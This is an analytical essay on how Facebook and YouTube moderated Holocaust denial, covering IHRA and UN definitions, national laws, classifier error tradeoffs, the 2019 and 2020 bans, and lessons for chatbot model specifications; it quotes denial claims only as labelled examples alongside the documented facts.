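# Lessons from platform moderation of Holocaust and genocide denial for AI content policy

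## What genocide denial is and who writes rules about it

Genocide denial is the claim that a well-documented genocide did not happen, or that its victims, methods or intent were made up. The best-known example is denial of the Holocaust, in which Nazi Germany and its accomplices murdered nearly six million Jews. Deniers also dispute the Ottoman Empire's destruction of the Armenians, the 1994 genocide of the Tutsi in Rwanda and the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica.

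Governments, international bodies and internet companies all write rules about denial. Some countries make it a crime. The largest social media companies banned it in 2019 and 2020, including Facebook, which had allowed it for years. Companies that build AI chatbots now also have to decide what their models should write when someone asks about denial or asks them to produce it.

### Denial and distortion

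The usual starting point is the *Working definition of Holocaust denial and distortion* from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. Its member countries adopted the definition by consensus in Toronto on 10 October 2013. The definition has no legal force. It defines denial as any attempt to claim that the Holocaust did not take place. Denial may include publicly doubting the main means of killing (gas chambers, mass shooting, starvation, torture) or the intent behind them. It also includes accusing Jews of making up or exaggerating the genocide for money or political advantage.

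Distortion admits the event but falsely shrinks, excuses or misattributes it. IHRA lists five forms:

- excusing or minimising the Holocaust, including the part that Germany's collaborators played
- grossly understating the number of victims, against reliable sources
- blaming the Jews for their own genocide
- presenting the Holocaust as a good thing
- shifting responsibility for the camps from Nazi Germany to other nations or ethnic groups

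The UN General Assembly used most of this wording in resolution 76/250, adopted on 20 January 2022, the eightieth anniversary of the Wannsee Conference, where Nazi officials coordinated the genocide. Israel proposed the resolution, and Germany helped to get it passed. According to *UN General Assembly adopts Resolution on Holocaust Denial* (2022), by the German Mission to the UN, 114 states co-sponsored it, and it was the first UN resolution to define Holocaust denial. DW's *UN adopts proposal against Holocaust denial* (2022) reports that the Assembly adopted it without a vote and that only Iran distanced itself from it.

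The Assembly dropped IHRA's remark that praise for the Holocaust, though closely connected to denial, is "not Holocaust denial". It put all five forms under the heading of "distortion and/or denial", a change that matters to anyone drafting a rule. It also urged states and social media companies to take active measures against both distortion and denial and to make such content easier to report.

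Four kinds of claim come up again and again:

| Kind of claim | Example | Documented fact |
|---|---|---|
| Outright denial | "The Holocaust is the greatest lie in history." | Nazi Germany and its accomplices murdered nearly six million Jews, a third of the Jewish people. |
| Minimising the death toll | Population figures from before and after the war leave no room for six million deaths. | Nearly six million died, and 1.5 million of them were children. |
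| Disputing the method | Auschwitz had no crematoria; the chimneys date from after the war. | The SS gassed Jews at Auschwitz and burned their bodies in crematoria there during the war. |
| Justifying the killing | The Jews brought it on themselves. | The Nazis hunted down civilians, infants included, because they were Jews. |

The example of outright denial comes from *JUSTICE* (2026), a legal journal that cites it as a statement German law punishes. The claims about population figures and chimneys come from an Instagram meme that the Oversight Board ruled on in *Holocaust Denial* (2024). Meta created and funds the board to review its moderation decisions.

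Denial and distortion can overlap. IHRA counts denying the "extent" of the extermination as denial and grossly understating the number of victims as distortion, so a post that understates the death toll can fit either definition. In the meme case, Meta treated the attack on the death toll as denial.

### Why a rule is hard to write

Denial is a false statement of fact, and the facts of the Holocaust are not in doubt. The Nuremberg trial of the leading Nazis created a public record of what the Brandeis Center, an American legal advocacy group, calls "unassailable evidence", and researchers have added to it for some seventy years. If falsehood were the only problem with denial, a rule could simply cite that record.

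But denial is usually also an attack on a group. To deny the murder of six million people is to imply that the survivors, the courts and the historians have all been lying, and deniers typically accuse Jews of organising the lie. For this reason IHRA calls denial an expression of antisemitism. Yad Vashem (2020), Israel's Holocaust memorial institution, had long argued that companies should class denial and distortion as hate speech, and it welcomed Facebook's ban.

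Denial also imitates historical inquiry. The clearest example is the British writer David Irving's libel suit against the historian Deborah Lipstadt, who had written that he deliberately distorted evidence. Irving lost in 2000, when the High Court in London found her charge substantially true. But the Holocaust Educational Trust, a British charity, points out that the trial let him present denial in public as an alternative academic view.

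Real historians revise the death tolls of particular camps, doubt particular witnesses and argue over when the Nazi leadership decided on extermination. IHRA protects that work by requiring that an understatement be "gross" and contradict reliable sources. A moderator with a long queue of posts and no training in the history will find these tests much harder to apply than a scholar will.

The Holocaust Educational Trust considers outright denial relatively easy to spot because it is so extreme, but finds distortion much harder to spot. Kathrin Meyer called distortion the more harmful of the two when she left her post as head of IHRA, as The Forward reported in *Holocaust distortion more dangerous than denial, warns departing IHRA chief Kathrin Meyer*. In guidance that the European Jewish Congress has republished, IHRA says that distortion feeds antisemitic narratives even when it is unintentional.

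A rule against falsehood and a rule against hate cover different posts. If a platform bans only false claims about the Holocaust, its moderators must remove a pupil's post that gives the death toll as two million, even if the pupil misread a textbook. They must also remove a post that blames Poland for building Auschwitz, which Nazi Germany built, even though that claim is not an attack on Jews. They have no ground to remove a post whose author regrets that the Nazis did not kill every Jew, because the author denies nothing.

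Now suppose the platform bans only attacks on a protected group, meaning people whom hate speech rules protect because of their religion, ethnicity, disability or a similar characteristic. Moderators would remove the post about finishing the job but leave the pupil's mistake up, probably rightly. A politely worded post that doubts the gas chambers and never mentions Jews is more difficult. Moderators can remove it under a hate rule only if the company has already decided that denial counts as an attack whatever its tone, as Facebook did in 2020.

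### What the law forbids

France made denial a crime with the Gayssot Act (Légifrance, *Loi n° 90-615 du 13 juillet 1990*, 1990). The offence is to contest the existence of crimes against humanity as the Nuremberg charter defined them. The Conseil constitutionnel (2016), which rules on whether French laws respect the constitution, upheld the offence. In the version of the law it examined, the penalty is a year in prison and a fine of 45,000 euros. The offence has since come to cover certain other crimes against humanity (Assemblée nationale, *Amendement N° CL42*).

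French legislators have also argued over distortion. A bill before the National Assembly in January 2026 would treat minimising, relativising or outrageously trivialising such a crime as contesting it. Faucillon and K/Bidi tried to delete that clause with *Amendement N° CL33* (2026) but failed. In October, the minister Aurore Bergé announced that the Senate would debate a government bill against racism and antisemitism on 14 December 2026 (Public Sénat, *Le projet de loi de lutte contre le racisme et l’antisémitisme*, 2026).

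Section 130(3) of Germany's criminal code already punishes both denial and trivialisation of the Holocaust. German law can do this because the constitutional protection of opinion does not cover false factual claims. But *JUSTICE* explains that when a statement mixes fact with value judgment, the law treats it as protected speech in cases of doubt.

In the United States, the First Amendment protects denial from punishment by the state. It does not bind private companies, so American companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI may forbid denial on their own services. Human rights lawyers disagree about whether companies should impose blanket bans. A company with users around the world can also obey stricter national laws by geo-blocking, which means hiding a post only in the countries where it is illegal.

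### How moderation works

Content moderation is how a platform decides which user posts to remove, restrict, label or leave up. On the big platforms, most posts appear before any employee has seen them. Platforms review a post when a user reports it or when a classifier (a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule) gives it a high score.

Software often makes the next decision too. It may judge the post acceptable or close the report without human review. Meta programmed its systems to close many reports this way during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it had fewer reviewers and wanted to save them for the cases it thought most dangerous.

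The remaining reports go to a human reviewer, who compares the post with the written rule. Most such rules have a context exception, which allows otherwise forbidden material when someone uses it to teach, report, condemn, study or satirise. Meta requires users to make such a purpose clear. A history teacher who uploads a Nazi propaganda film for a lesson but adds no caption may therefore have it removed.

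If the reviewer finds a violation, the company can delete the post or take a milder step, such as adding a warning label or reducing the post's circulation. Both the person who posted it and the person who reported it may appeal. On Facebook and Instagram, a final appeal can reach the Oversight Board, which takes only a few cases. Meta has to follow the Board's ruling on the individual post but can decline its wider recommendations.

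A moderation system can make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a post that the system wrongly treats as a violation. This leads to over-removal, such as taking down a history lesson or a criticism of denial. A false negative is a violation that the system misses. This leads to under-removal, where the denial stays up.

A company can usually reduce either missed denial or wrongful removals only by accepting more of the other. Because denial is rare, even a low rate of wrongful flags can produce more mistaken removals than correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred of a million posts about the Holocaust denies it. A classifier that catches 90% of the denial and wrongly flags 2% of everything else would remove 9,000 denial posts and miss 1,000. It would also remove 19,800 legitimate posts, so more than two-thirds of its removals would be mistakes.

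The company can require a higher score before removing a post. Say the classifier then catches only 60% of the denial and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest. Wrongful removals fall to 1,980, but 4,000 denial posts now stay up. A better classifier would improve both figures. In 2020 Yad Vashem's chairman, Avner Shalev, wrote to Facebook's chief executive that keywords, phrases and algorithms were not enough to identify antisemitism and that the work needed human understanding. Software analyzes text far better now than it did then, but it still cannot detect a purpose that the user has not expressed.

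### What a model specification is

An AI chatbot generates a reply to each request, so its developer has no queue of posts to moderate. The developer influences replies mainly through training, and also through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers in several parts of the world have begun to publish model specifications, which state how their models should behave. In the European Union, developers who sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to describing, among other things, the topics on which a model should refuse requests, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

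OpenAI released its first Model Spec in 2024. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version, dated 29 October 2026, which reorganised the document around five values. Earlier that year, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explained that some rules are fixed, and neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override them. The rest are defaults, which apply until someone with the authority to change them does so.

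Models do not always follow their specifications, and OpenAI gives several reasons. Training can lag behind revisions to the text, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then get a new question wrong. Much of the value of these documents is that outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with its developer's stated intentions. But outsiders mostly cannot learn how hard a developer works to close the gap, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as a major unknown. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, wants developers to publish their methods and how well their models comply.

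Both kinds of moderation error have counterparts in chatbots. Over-refusal is a model's refusal of a request that its developer's rules were meant to allow, such as a teacher's request for a list of deniers' arguments with rebuttals. The counterpart of under-removal is a chatbot stating a falsehood itself, for example by telling a pupil that a few hundred thousand Jews died in the Holocaust, when the number was nearly six million. This is more serious than Meta failing to remove a user's denial post from Instagram, because the company's own product wrote the falsehood.

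Moderators also have more evidence than models. A moderator can look at a finished post, its caption, the comments under it and the account behind it. A model has little beyond the conversation, and OpenAI concedes that the user's intent and the later use of the text are rarely known. But a model can choose the words of its answer, while a moderator can't choose the words of a post. If a user asks a loaded question about the death toll, the model can give the correct figure and explain where the false one comes from.

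Transformation requests, which ask the model to translate, summarise, classify or edit a text the user supplies, fit neither description neatly. A historian who pastes in an old denial pamphlet and asks for an English translation needs the model to write out every false claim accurately, as a record of what someone else asserted.

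## Facebook from 2009 to 2026: denial allowed, then banned

For more than a decade, Facebook let users deny the Holocaust as long as they did not also threaten or attack anyone. It hid the posts in some of the countries where denial is a crime. Facebook banned Holocaust denial in October 2020, after twice defending its earlier policy in public.

### The defence of 2009

In October 2008 an activist group called the Jewish Internet Defense Force wrote to Facebook about five groups with names such as "Holocaust is a Myth". Brian Cuban, a Dallas lawyer, complained about the same five a few weeks later. Both told the company that denial was illegal in several countries and that its terms of use forbade users to break any national law. The Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs' *Facebook, Holocaust Denial, and Anti-Semitism 2.0* reconstructs the correspondence. Facebook answered Cuban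 with a stock email that did not mention denial. In it, the company said it removed groups that threatened violence or expressed hatred of individuals, but not groups that spoke out against countries, political entities or ideas. It did not explain what it did about hatred of a whole people.

The technology site CNET covered the story in May 2009, and this time Facebook gave a direct answer. Its spokesman Barry Schnitt called denial repulsive and ignorant but defended people's right to discuss it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Facebook changing its tune on Holocaust deniers?* (2009) reports that he said Facebook would, however, act against pages that attacked an individual or that threatened or incited violence.

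Schnitt also thought it safer for deniers to speak openly on Facebook, under their real names and in view of their friends and colleagues, than in private. The Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs replied that the administrators of a Facebook group can delete objections and expel the people who raise them. Denial groups therefore help deniers find one another but allow little debate.

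Facebook's chief privacy officer, Chris Kelly, went further than Schnitt and conceded that hate motivates denial, but he saw a difficulty because deniers do not always express that hate clearly. However, the terms of service that took effect on 1 May 2009 banned "hateful" content and did not require the hate to be obvious. If denial is hateful by nature, Facebook was exempting one form of hatred from its own rule.

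On 11 May the company removed two of the five groups. Schnitt said they had become a forum for promoting hate, and that Facebook would watch the others and remove them if their members' discussions went the same way (J. Weekly, 2009). So moderators acted on the discussion around the denial, not on the denial itself.

Schnitt answered the legal complaint by pointing to geo-blocking. Facebook had recently begun using IP addresses to hide Nazi-related and denial content from people in certain European countries where it was illegal. He compared such content with homosexual content, which some countries also ban and which Facebook did not intend to remove worldwide.

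In 2017 The Guardian published Facebook's internal guidelines for moderators. According to The Forward's *Leaked Facebook Document Shows Lax Policy On Holocaust Deniers*, Facebook told moderators to act on Holocaust denial in only four of the 14 countries that outlawed it: Austria, France, Germany and Israel. It chose those four because it had concluded that only they actually prosecuted companies for distributing denial.

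### Zuckerberg's argument from intent

On 18 July 2018 the news site Recode published an interview in which the journalist Kara Swisher asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, why he did not ban the conspiracy site Infowars. Zuckerberg, who is Jewish, raised Holocaust denial himself as an example of offensive content that Facebook should leave up.

Reason's *In Defense of Mark Zuckerberg Letting Holocaust Deniers Use Facebook* reproduces Zuckerberg's exchange with Swisher. He argued that people get things wrong and said he did not think deniers were "intentionally getting it wrong". When Swisher objected that they might be, he fell back on the weaker claim that it is hard to know what anyone intends. He opposed removing people from the platform for being wrong, even many times. Facebook would let deniers keep their pages as long as they were not organising harm or attacking someone,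 but it did not have to distribute their posts widely.

The historian Deborah Lipstadt, whom David Irving had sued for libel, argued that Holocaust denial is always deliberate rather than an honest mistake (Lipstadt, 2018). For deniers to be right, survivors would have to be wrong, and so would the villagers who watched their Jewish neighbours being marched to the pits, every historian who has studied the subject since 1945, and the killers themselves. Some defendants in war crimes trials said that they had been forced to kill, she wrote, but none said that the killing did not happen.

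Her other evidence came from the trial, for which her defence team traced Irving's "proofs" to their sources and found a falsification, an invention, a changed date or some other untruth in each of his historical claims. She concluded that documents will not stop denial, because deniers are antisemites and white supremacists who present their politics as scholarship. She also thought that Zuckerberg, by treating denial as a mistake, had left open the possibility that deniers were right.

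This is a strong case against people who produce denial, since someone who changes the date on a document has seen the real one, but it is weaker against people who pass denial on. Reason agreed that many leading deniers lie deliberately but pointed out that other users share their material naively, just as people fall for hoaxes about vaccines or the moon landing.

Zuckerberg was right that a moderator cannot reliably tell users who are lying from users who have been deceived. Suppose two users post the same sentence, which claims that population statistics rule out six million deaths. One made up the statistics, while the other copied the sentence from a cousin and believes it. To tell them apart, a moderator would have to know what each had read, whether anyone had corrected them and what they privately thought, and the posts contain none of this.

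Facebook could still have removed both posts for what they said, without accusing either author of lying. Rules against hate speech generally work this way. A moderator who removes a racist post does not first check whether the author sincerely believes it. Intent matters more when a company decides whether to punish the author, for instance by closing an account. Zuckerberg treated removing a post and expelling a person as one question when he spoke of taking "someone off the platform".

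He also distinguished between attacks on individuals and claims about groups. In the same interview he said that telling a victim of the Sandy Hook school shooting "you're a liar" was harassment and that Facebook would remove it. An article from Santa Clara University contrasts this with his position on the Holocaust, that denying an entire group's suffering to the world at large did not count as attacking individuals. If Lipstadt is right about what denial implies, the distinction is hard to defend, because Facebook would protect a single survivor from being called a liar but allow the same accusation against all survivors.

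Zuckerberg emailed Swisher a clarification within hours of publication, the day after they recorded the conversation. He wrote that he "absolutely didn't intend to defend the intent" of deniers. Kelleher (2018), in *‘I Personally Find Holocaust Denial Deeply Offensive,’* wrote that he had clarified his comments "sort of". The policy stayed the same. According to the rest of the email, which Fisher quotes in *Zuckerberg Clarifies Comments Defending Holocaust-Denying Posts On Facebook*, Facebook would cut most of the distribution of posts that fact-checkers rated false and remove posts that advocated violence or hate against a group. Zuckerberg added that good speech is often the best way to fight bad speech.

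The email no longer included the charitable view of deniers, which had caused most of the anger. The remaining argument rested on the assumption that denial is a falsehood and not, in itself, hate against a group. The following week, a legal organisation called the Lawfare Project sent Facebook takedown notices, and the company removed or blocked several denial posts in a number of countries, according to J-Wire's *International legal group works to remove Holocaust-denial content on Facebook* (2018).

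### The ban of October 2020

By the summer of 2020 Facebook was already removing posts that celebrated, defended or tried to justify the Holocaust, mocked its victims or accused them of lying, according to a spokesperson. But it did not remove content "simply for being untruthful", the Taipei Times (2020) reported. A user who wrote that survivors had invented the gas chambers was therefore breaking the rules, while one who wrote only that there had been no gas chambers was not, although the second claim implies the first.

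Meta, Facebook's parent company, later confirmed this reading to the Oversight Board. It said that before the ban, moderators would have removed denial only if the post also contained other hate speech or broke another rule. The Board thought Meta had been reading its rules too narrowly. The rules already forbade mocking "the concept, events or victims of hate crimes", which the Board thought covered most denial. If so, Facebook could have acted years earlier without writing a new rule.

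The spokesperson also said that Facebook kept denial groups out of its recommendations and removed references to denial from its search predictions. A study published that August, which covered 36 Facebook groups with a total of 366,000 followers, contradicted this. When the researchers typed "Holocaust" into the search box, Facebook suggested denial pages, which led to publishers of denial books and to pages about Irving, according to Jewish News' *Facebook algorithms accused of ‘actively promoting’ Holocaust denial*. This undercut Zuckerberg's 2018 compromise, because he had defended leaving denial up partly by arguing that Facebook need not spread it.

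Holocaust survivors were campaigning against the policy at the same time. The Claims Conference, which negotiates compensation for victims of the Nazis, organised a campaign called #NoDenyingIt. Every day it posted a video on Facebook in which a survivor asked Zuckerberg to remove denial as hate speech (Fortune, 2020). The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, was helping to lead a separate campaign against Facebook, Stop Hate for Profit.

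On 12 October 2020, Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of content policy, announced that the company would prohibit "any content that denies or distorts the Holocaust". YouTube had banned denial the year before. In *Removing Holocaust Denial Content*, Bickert attributed the change to a well-documented rise in antisemitism around the world and an alarming level of ignorance about the Holocaust, especially among young people.

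The same day, Facebook added "denying or distorting information about the Holocaust" to its hate speech rules. It put the phrase in Tier 1, the most serious of three tiers, in a list of dehumanising comparisons and generalisations. The company had recently banned another form of antisemitism, the stereotype that Jews collectively run the world. The new clause named no genocide other than the Holocaust.

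Zuckerberg said his thinking had changed as he saw data on rising antisemitic violence. He did not say that moderators had become better at judging intent. Platformer's *Facebook rethinks Holocaust denial* reports that a study by the Centre for Analysis of the Radical Right had influenced the company, and that the ADL's count of antisemitic incidents in the United States had reached a record in 2019. The ADL, which began counting in 1979, recorded 2,107 incidents that year.

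In 2018, Zuckerberg defended leaving deniers' posts up partly because the deniers might be misinformed, but Facebook later cited widespread misinformation as a reason for the ban. The change makes sense if the aim is to protect readers, because readers who know little about the Holocaust are easier to mislead, whatever the person who wrote the post believes.

Facebook also promised that, starting later in 2020, it would direct anyone who searched for terms associated with the Holocaust or its denial to reliable information on other websites. This responds to ignorance more directly than removing false posts does, because removing a post doesn't teach a pupil anything.

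### How good the survey evidence was

As evidence of ignorance, Bickert cited a survey in which almost a quarter of American adults aged 18 to 39 said that the Holocaust was a myth, that it had been exaggerated or that they weren't sure. The survey came from the Claims Conference, which was also running the survivors' campaign. The Claims Conference's *First-Ever 50-State Survey On Holocaust Knowledge Of American Millennials And Gen Z* (2020), released less than four weeks before the ban, publicised both the survey and the campaign. Interviewers questioned 1,000 people nationwide and another 200 in each state, by phone and online. The poll may be sound even though an organisation with a cause commissioned it, but the method behind the figure deserves a closer look.

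The exact figure was 23%, which combined three answers. According to the Miami Herald, respondents said that the Holocaust happened but the number of Jews who died has been greatly exaggerated, that it is a myth and did not happen, or that they were unsure. The Jewish Journal gives 15% for myth and exaggeration together, which leaves about 8% unsure. The survey also found that 10% either did not believe the Holocaust happened or were unsure, according to the World Jewish Congress' *More than one in 10 American young adults say Jews caused the Holocaust* (2020). Only 3% said outright that it had not happened.

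Bickert described the survey figure accurately, but a hurried reader could mistake "almost a quarter" for the share of young Americans who deny the Holocaust.

Slate's *Do Millennials Really Believe the Holocaust Was “Exaggerated”—or Caused by Jews?* (2020) criticized the survey more broadly for mixing up knowledge with attitudes. In one much-quoted result, 36% of respondents thought two million or fewer Jews had died. The pollsters had offered six numbers, four of which were two million or lower, so a person guessing at random would usually have picked one of those. The right answer, six million, was still the most common choice, at 37%.

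The survey also reported that 11% of respondents believed the Jews caused the Holocaust. The question was open-ended, asking who or what caused it, and people could give several answers. The polling firm could not immediately tell Slate how many had named only Jews. Some respondents may have meant that hatred of Jews was the cause.

The Pew Research Center had tested whether ignorance and hostility go together in a survey published in January 2020. About 15% of respondents underestimated the Holocaust's death toll, and roughly nine in ten of those people reported warm or neutral feelings towards Jews. A pollster who counts every low guess as denial will therefore mostly count people who just don't know the number.

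Earlier polling on Holocaust denial had also produced misleading results. In a survey for the American Jewish Committee, the pollster Roper asked Americans whether it seemed "possible" or "impossible" that the extermination of the Jews "never happened", and 22% appeared to think it might not have. The double negative had confused people, and in 1994 Roper admitted the question was flawed. When Gallup let people explain their views in their own words, only about 4% had real doubts.

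In December 2023 The Economist and the pollster YouGov reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls the survey "almost certainly wrong". The problem was more who answered than how the question was worded. It was an opt-in poll, so the respondents were volunteers recruited online, often for money, and not a random sample.

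Pew put the same question, word for word, to a panel recruited by post from random home addresses. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group. Pew blames the opt-in poll's result on "bogus respondents", who rush through surveys to collect the reward and often claim to be young. In an earlier opt-in poll, 12% of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

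Pew's experiment does not refute the survey that Facebook used. That survey asked different questions, and the Claims Conference says it chose its respondents at random and reached some by phone. But both surveys suggest that a few percent of young Americans were outright deniers and that a much larger group was ignorant or unsure.

The survey is evidence of ignorance about the Holocaust, which is what Facebook cited it for. It does not show that a large part of a generation had turned to denial, and it can't show whether removing posts would change what people believe. Similarly, the figures on antisemitic incidents record a rise in attacks but not how much denial on Facebook contributed to it. Platformer, which welcomed the ban, conceded that it is difficult to say how much antisemites had gained from the old policy. The best argument for the ban does not depend on any of these numbers.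 If denial is an attack on Jews, it belongs under a hate speech rule even if only 3% of people believe it.

### What changed after the ban

Facebook began removing denial on the day of the announcement, but Bickert warned that training reviewers and software would take time. Later that month, according to Jewish Insider's *Facebook content policy chief explains Holocaust denial ban*, she said full enforcement was still some weeks away. The ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, complained that pages devoted to denial were still easy to find.

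Six weeks after the ban, The Markup (2020) found several of these pages still active. At least one, "Holohoax tales", was explicit, while others avoided mentioning the Holocaust. The Institute for Historical Review, which outside monitors identify as a denial organisation, had a page with more than 1,300 followers. Greenblatt told The Markup that denial works best when deniers mix in enough fact to confuse readers, including moderators. A moderator who reads one post at a time may find nothing to remove on such a page, even though the people who run it are well-known deniers.

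The best evidence on the longer-term effect comes from an assessment that the Oversight Board commissioned for its 2024 review of the ban. It covered only public posts, mostly through a research tool called CrowdTangle. Use of terms such as "Holohoax" had fallen markedly since October 2020. But denial itself may have fallen less, since some users had switched to altered spellings or to memes that imply it. Denial was easier to find on Instagram than on Facebook and got more interaction there.

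The assessment is also relevant to Facebook's promise about searches. Neutral or factual search terms brought up credible results, but some loaded terms still led to denial. People who search for loaded terms probably most need a reliable source.

Meta could not tell the Board how accurately it enforced the ban. Its reviewers labelled what they removed as "hate speech", with no separate label for denial, so the company had no count of the denial it caught or of the legitimate posts it removed by mistake. Outsiders had to rely on spot checks. The ADL gave Meta a C in its 2022 report card on online Holocaust denial. In an ADL investigation published in August 2023, Instagram recommended virulently antisemitic accounts to a test account posing as a 14-year-old.

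### The later rewordings

On 23 November 2022 Meta reorganised its hate speech rules and dropped the word "distortion". "Holocaust denial" stayed in Tier 1, now listed as one example of "harmful stereotypes historically linked to intimidation, exclusion, or violence". The Oversight Board found the ban clear enough for users to follow, though less clear than the 2020 version.

It objected, among other things, that ten months earlier the UN General Assembly had urged social media companies to act against distortion as well as denial. The change matters for posts that admit the genocide but falsify part of it. Suppose a user writes that Germany alone deported Hungary's Jews and that no Hungarian official took part. In fact, Hungarian authorities helped deport more than 400,000 Jews in 1944. The post plainly violated the 2020 wording because it distorts information about the Holocaust. To find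 a violation under the 2022 wording, a moderator would have to call the post "Holocaust denial", although its author denies neither the killing nor the German plan behind it.

The Board also objected to the new heading. Denial draws on antisemitic stereotypes, but not every denial post contains one. A moderator who takes the heading literally might therefore leave up a polite post that never mentions Jews.

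When the Board ruled in January 2024, Instagram's Community Guidelines did not mention Holocaust denial. Users had to follow a link to Facebook's rules to learn that it was forbidden. Meta had promised to align the two sets of rules but had postponed the work to deal with new regulations.

In January 2025 Meta loosened its hate speech rules more generally, most visibly on immigration and gender. It kept the ban on Holocaust denial.

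## YouTube in 2019: a ban on denial that also removed history teaching

YouTube banned Holocaust denial on 5 June 2019, sixteen months before Facebook did. It began enforcing the ban the same day and took down thousands of videos and channels within about a week. Some belonged to neo-Nazis and other white supremacists, but others belonged to history teachers, anti-racist groups and people who make videos refuting Holocaust denial.

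### The restrictions of 2017

Two years earlier, YouTube had left supremacist videos up but limited recommendations, comments and sharing. When it announced the 2019 rule, YouTube said these limits had cut the videos' views by 80% on average, but it did not explain how it had measured this. The figure covers supremacist videos in general, so it may not hold for denial videos.

The approach resembles Mark Zuckerberg's position in 2018 that Facebook could leave denial up without spreading it. An 80% fall is a large effect for a measure that deletes nothing. But the people who kept watching had probably searched for the videos or followed links from other sites, so the limits would have done more to protect people who might come across such a video by chance than to hinder people who wanted it.

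Mistakes also do less damage when the company restricts a video instead of deleting it. In 2018 YouTube reviewed a video by the YouTuber Rational Disconnect that opened with clips from Infowars and other conspiracy outlets and then rebutted their arguments. According to The Daily Beast's *YouTube Crackdown on Extremism Also Deleted Videos Combating Extremism*, YouTube told him that the video broke no rule but was "offensive". It closed the comments and blocked advertising for almost a year, but people could still watch the video. On the day of the new rule, YouTube deleted it.

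### The rule of 5 June 2019

YouTube said it would remove content "denying that well-documented violent events" took place. Its two examples were the Holocaust and the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, which some conspiracy theorists claim was staged. In the same announcement, it banned videos that claim one group is superior in order to justify discrimination, including videos that promote or glorify Nazi ideology.

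In a report carried by RNZ, *YouTube bans Holocaust denial videos in policy reversal* (2019), Reuters called the ban a major reversal and noted that YouTube had not explained the change. YouTube admitted that some of the videos it would now remove were useful to researchers and campaigners who study hate to fight it, and said it was exploring ways to give them access.

YouTube moderators can use one rule against denial of the Holocaust, the genocide in Rwanda or a terrorist attack, so the company does not have to write a new clause after every atrocity. Facebook's later clause named only the Holocaust. Google's *Transparency Report* describes a video that YouTube removed under its rule after a user reported it. The video claimed that the Christchurch mosque shootings of March 2019 were fake.

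However, someone at YouTube has to decide which events are well documented, and the announcement gave no list of them and no test for identifying them. The Holocaust is an easy case, but the decision is harder when a government disputes the event, or in the first hours after an attack, when honest people may doubt the early reports.

YouTube put Sandy Hook denial and Holocaust denial under the same rule, whereas Zuckerberg had treated them differently. It also extended its hate speech policy to protect victims of major violent events and their relatives. A moderator can therefore treat a politely worded video that casts doubt on the gas chambers as an attack on the victims, even if it never mentions Jews.

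YouTube has since broadened the wording. Its current *Hate speech policy* forbids "Denial or minimization of a well-documented, major violent event" or of its victimhood. One of its examples of a forbidden statement is that people died in the event, "but a truly insignificant number". A moderator who read the 2019 sentence literally might have left up a video that put the Holocaust's death toll at 300,000, when the number was nearly six million, because the speaker admits that the Holocaust took place. The current wording clearly forbids such a video. But it still doesn't easily cover a video that blames Poland for building Auschwitz, which Nazi Germany built, because that claim shifts the blame without minimising the crime.

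### The history teaching and journalism that YouTube removed

Scott Allsop taught history at a British school in Romania. His YouTube channel held about 120 archive clips for teachers and students, covering a thousand years of world history. About a tenth were about the Nazis, including Hitler's speech after he became chancellor and Joseph Goebbels talking about propaganda.

On the evening of 5 June, YouTube terminated Allsop's whole channel for "multiple or severe violations" of its hate speech policy. BuzzFeed News' *This History Teacher Had His Educational YouTube Channel Banned* reports that pupils had a history exam the following Tuesday. Roberts reports in *Teacher's GCSE history videos banned over 'hate speech'* that Allsop knew of two other history teachers who had lost their channels the same day.

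YouTube restored Allsop's channel late that night, at first with only about 100 clips fully accessible and later with all of them. He had appealed, but he credited the reversal to the attention his complaint got on Twitter, where it got more than 12,000 likes, Tubefilter reports.

The termination is hard to reconcile with what YouTube had promised that day. In its *FAQs* on the new rule, YouTube said it would remove older videos without a strike (a formal penalty) and terminate only channels "dedicated to violating these policies". Nine-tenths of Allsop's clips were unrelated to the Nazis.

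The journalist Ford Fischer films political rallies, and documentary makers use his footage. According to The Verge's *YouTube’s new policies are catching educators, journalists, and activists in the crossfire*, YouTube removed two of his roughly 1,000 videos and, about an hour after announcing the rule, stopped all advertising on his channel. One video showed people confronting a Holocaust denier, and the other was an unedited speech by the white supremacist Mike Peinovich, also known as Mike Enoch. The documentary series *Documenting Hate* had used the Peinovich footage. Fischer told Fox News that YouTube took seven months to admit its mistake, which cost him thousands of dollars.

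The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), an American organisation that tracks hate groups, had lobbied Google for years to act against white supremacy. YouTube removed an SPLC video of a journalist interviewing the Holocaust denier David Irving. Heidi Beirich, who ran the SPLC's Intelligence Project, appealed, and YouTube restored the video several days later with a warning that some viewers might find it offensive. YouTube also took down the channel of a research centre on extremism at California State University, San Bernardino, and restored it after the Los Angeles Times asked about it.

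YouTube also suspended DenyingHistoryTalk, a channel devoted to debunking Holocaust denial. It removed a seven-year-old video by One People's Project, an anti-racist group, showing that a neo-Nazi organisation's flags came from China. The Daily Beast does not report that YouTube restored the channel or the video. YouTube restored Rational Disconnect's video within a day of his complaint, without the old restrictions.

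Meanwhile, many of the videos the rule targeted stayed up. Right Wing Watch, which monitors the American far right, had made a video about the broadcaster Rick Wiles, who claimed that "the synagogue of Satan" controlled YouTube. YouTube restricted Right Wing Watch's video and left Wiles's original online. Rational Disconnect thought that far-right users escaped the rule by using coded language, while their critics used plain words to be understood.

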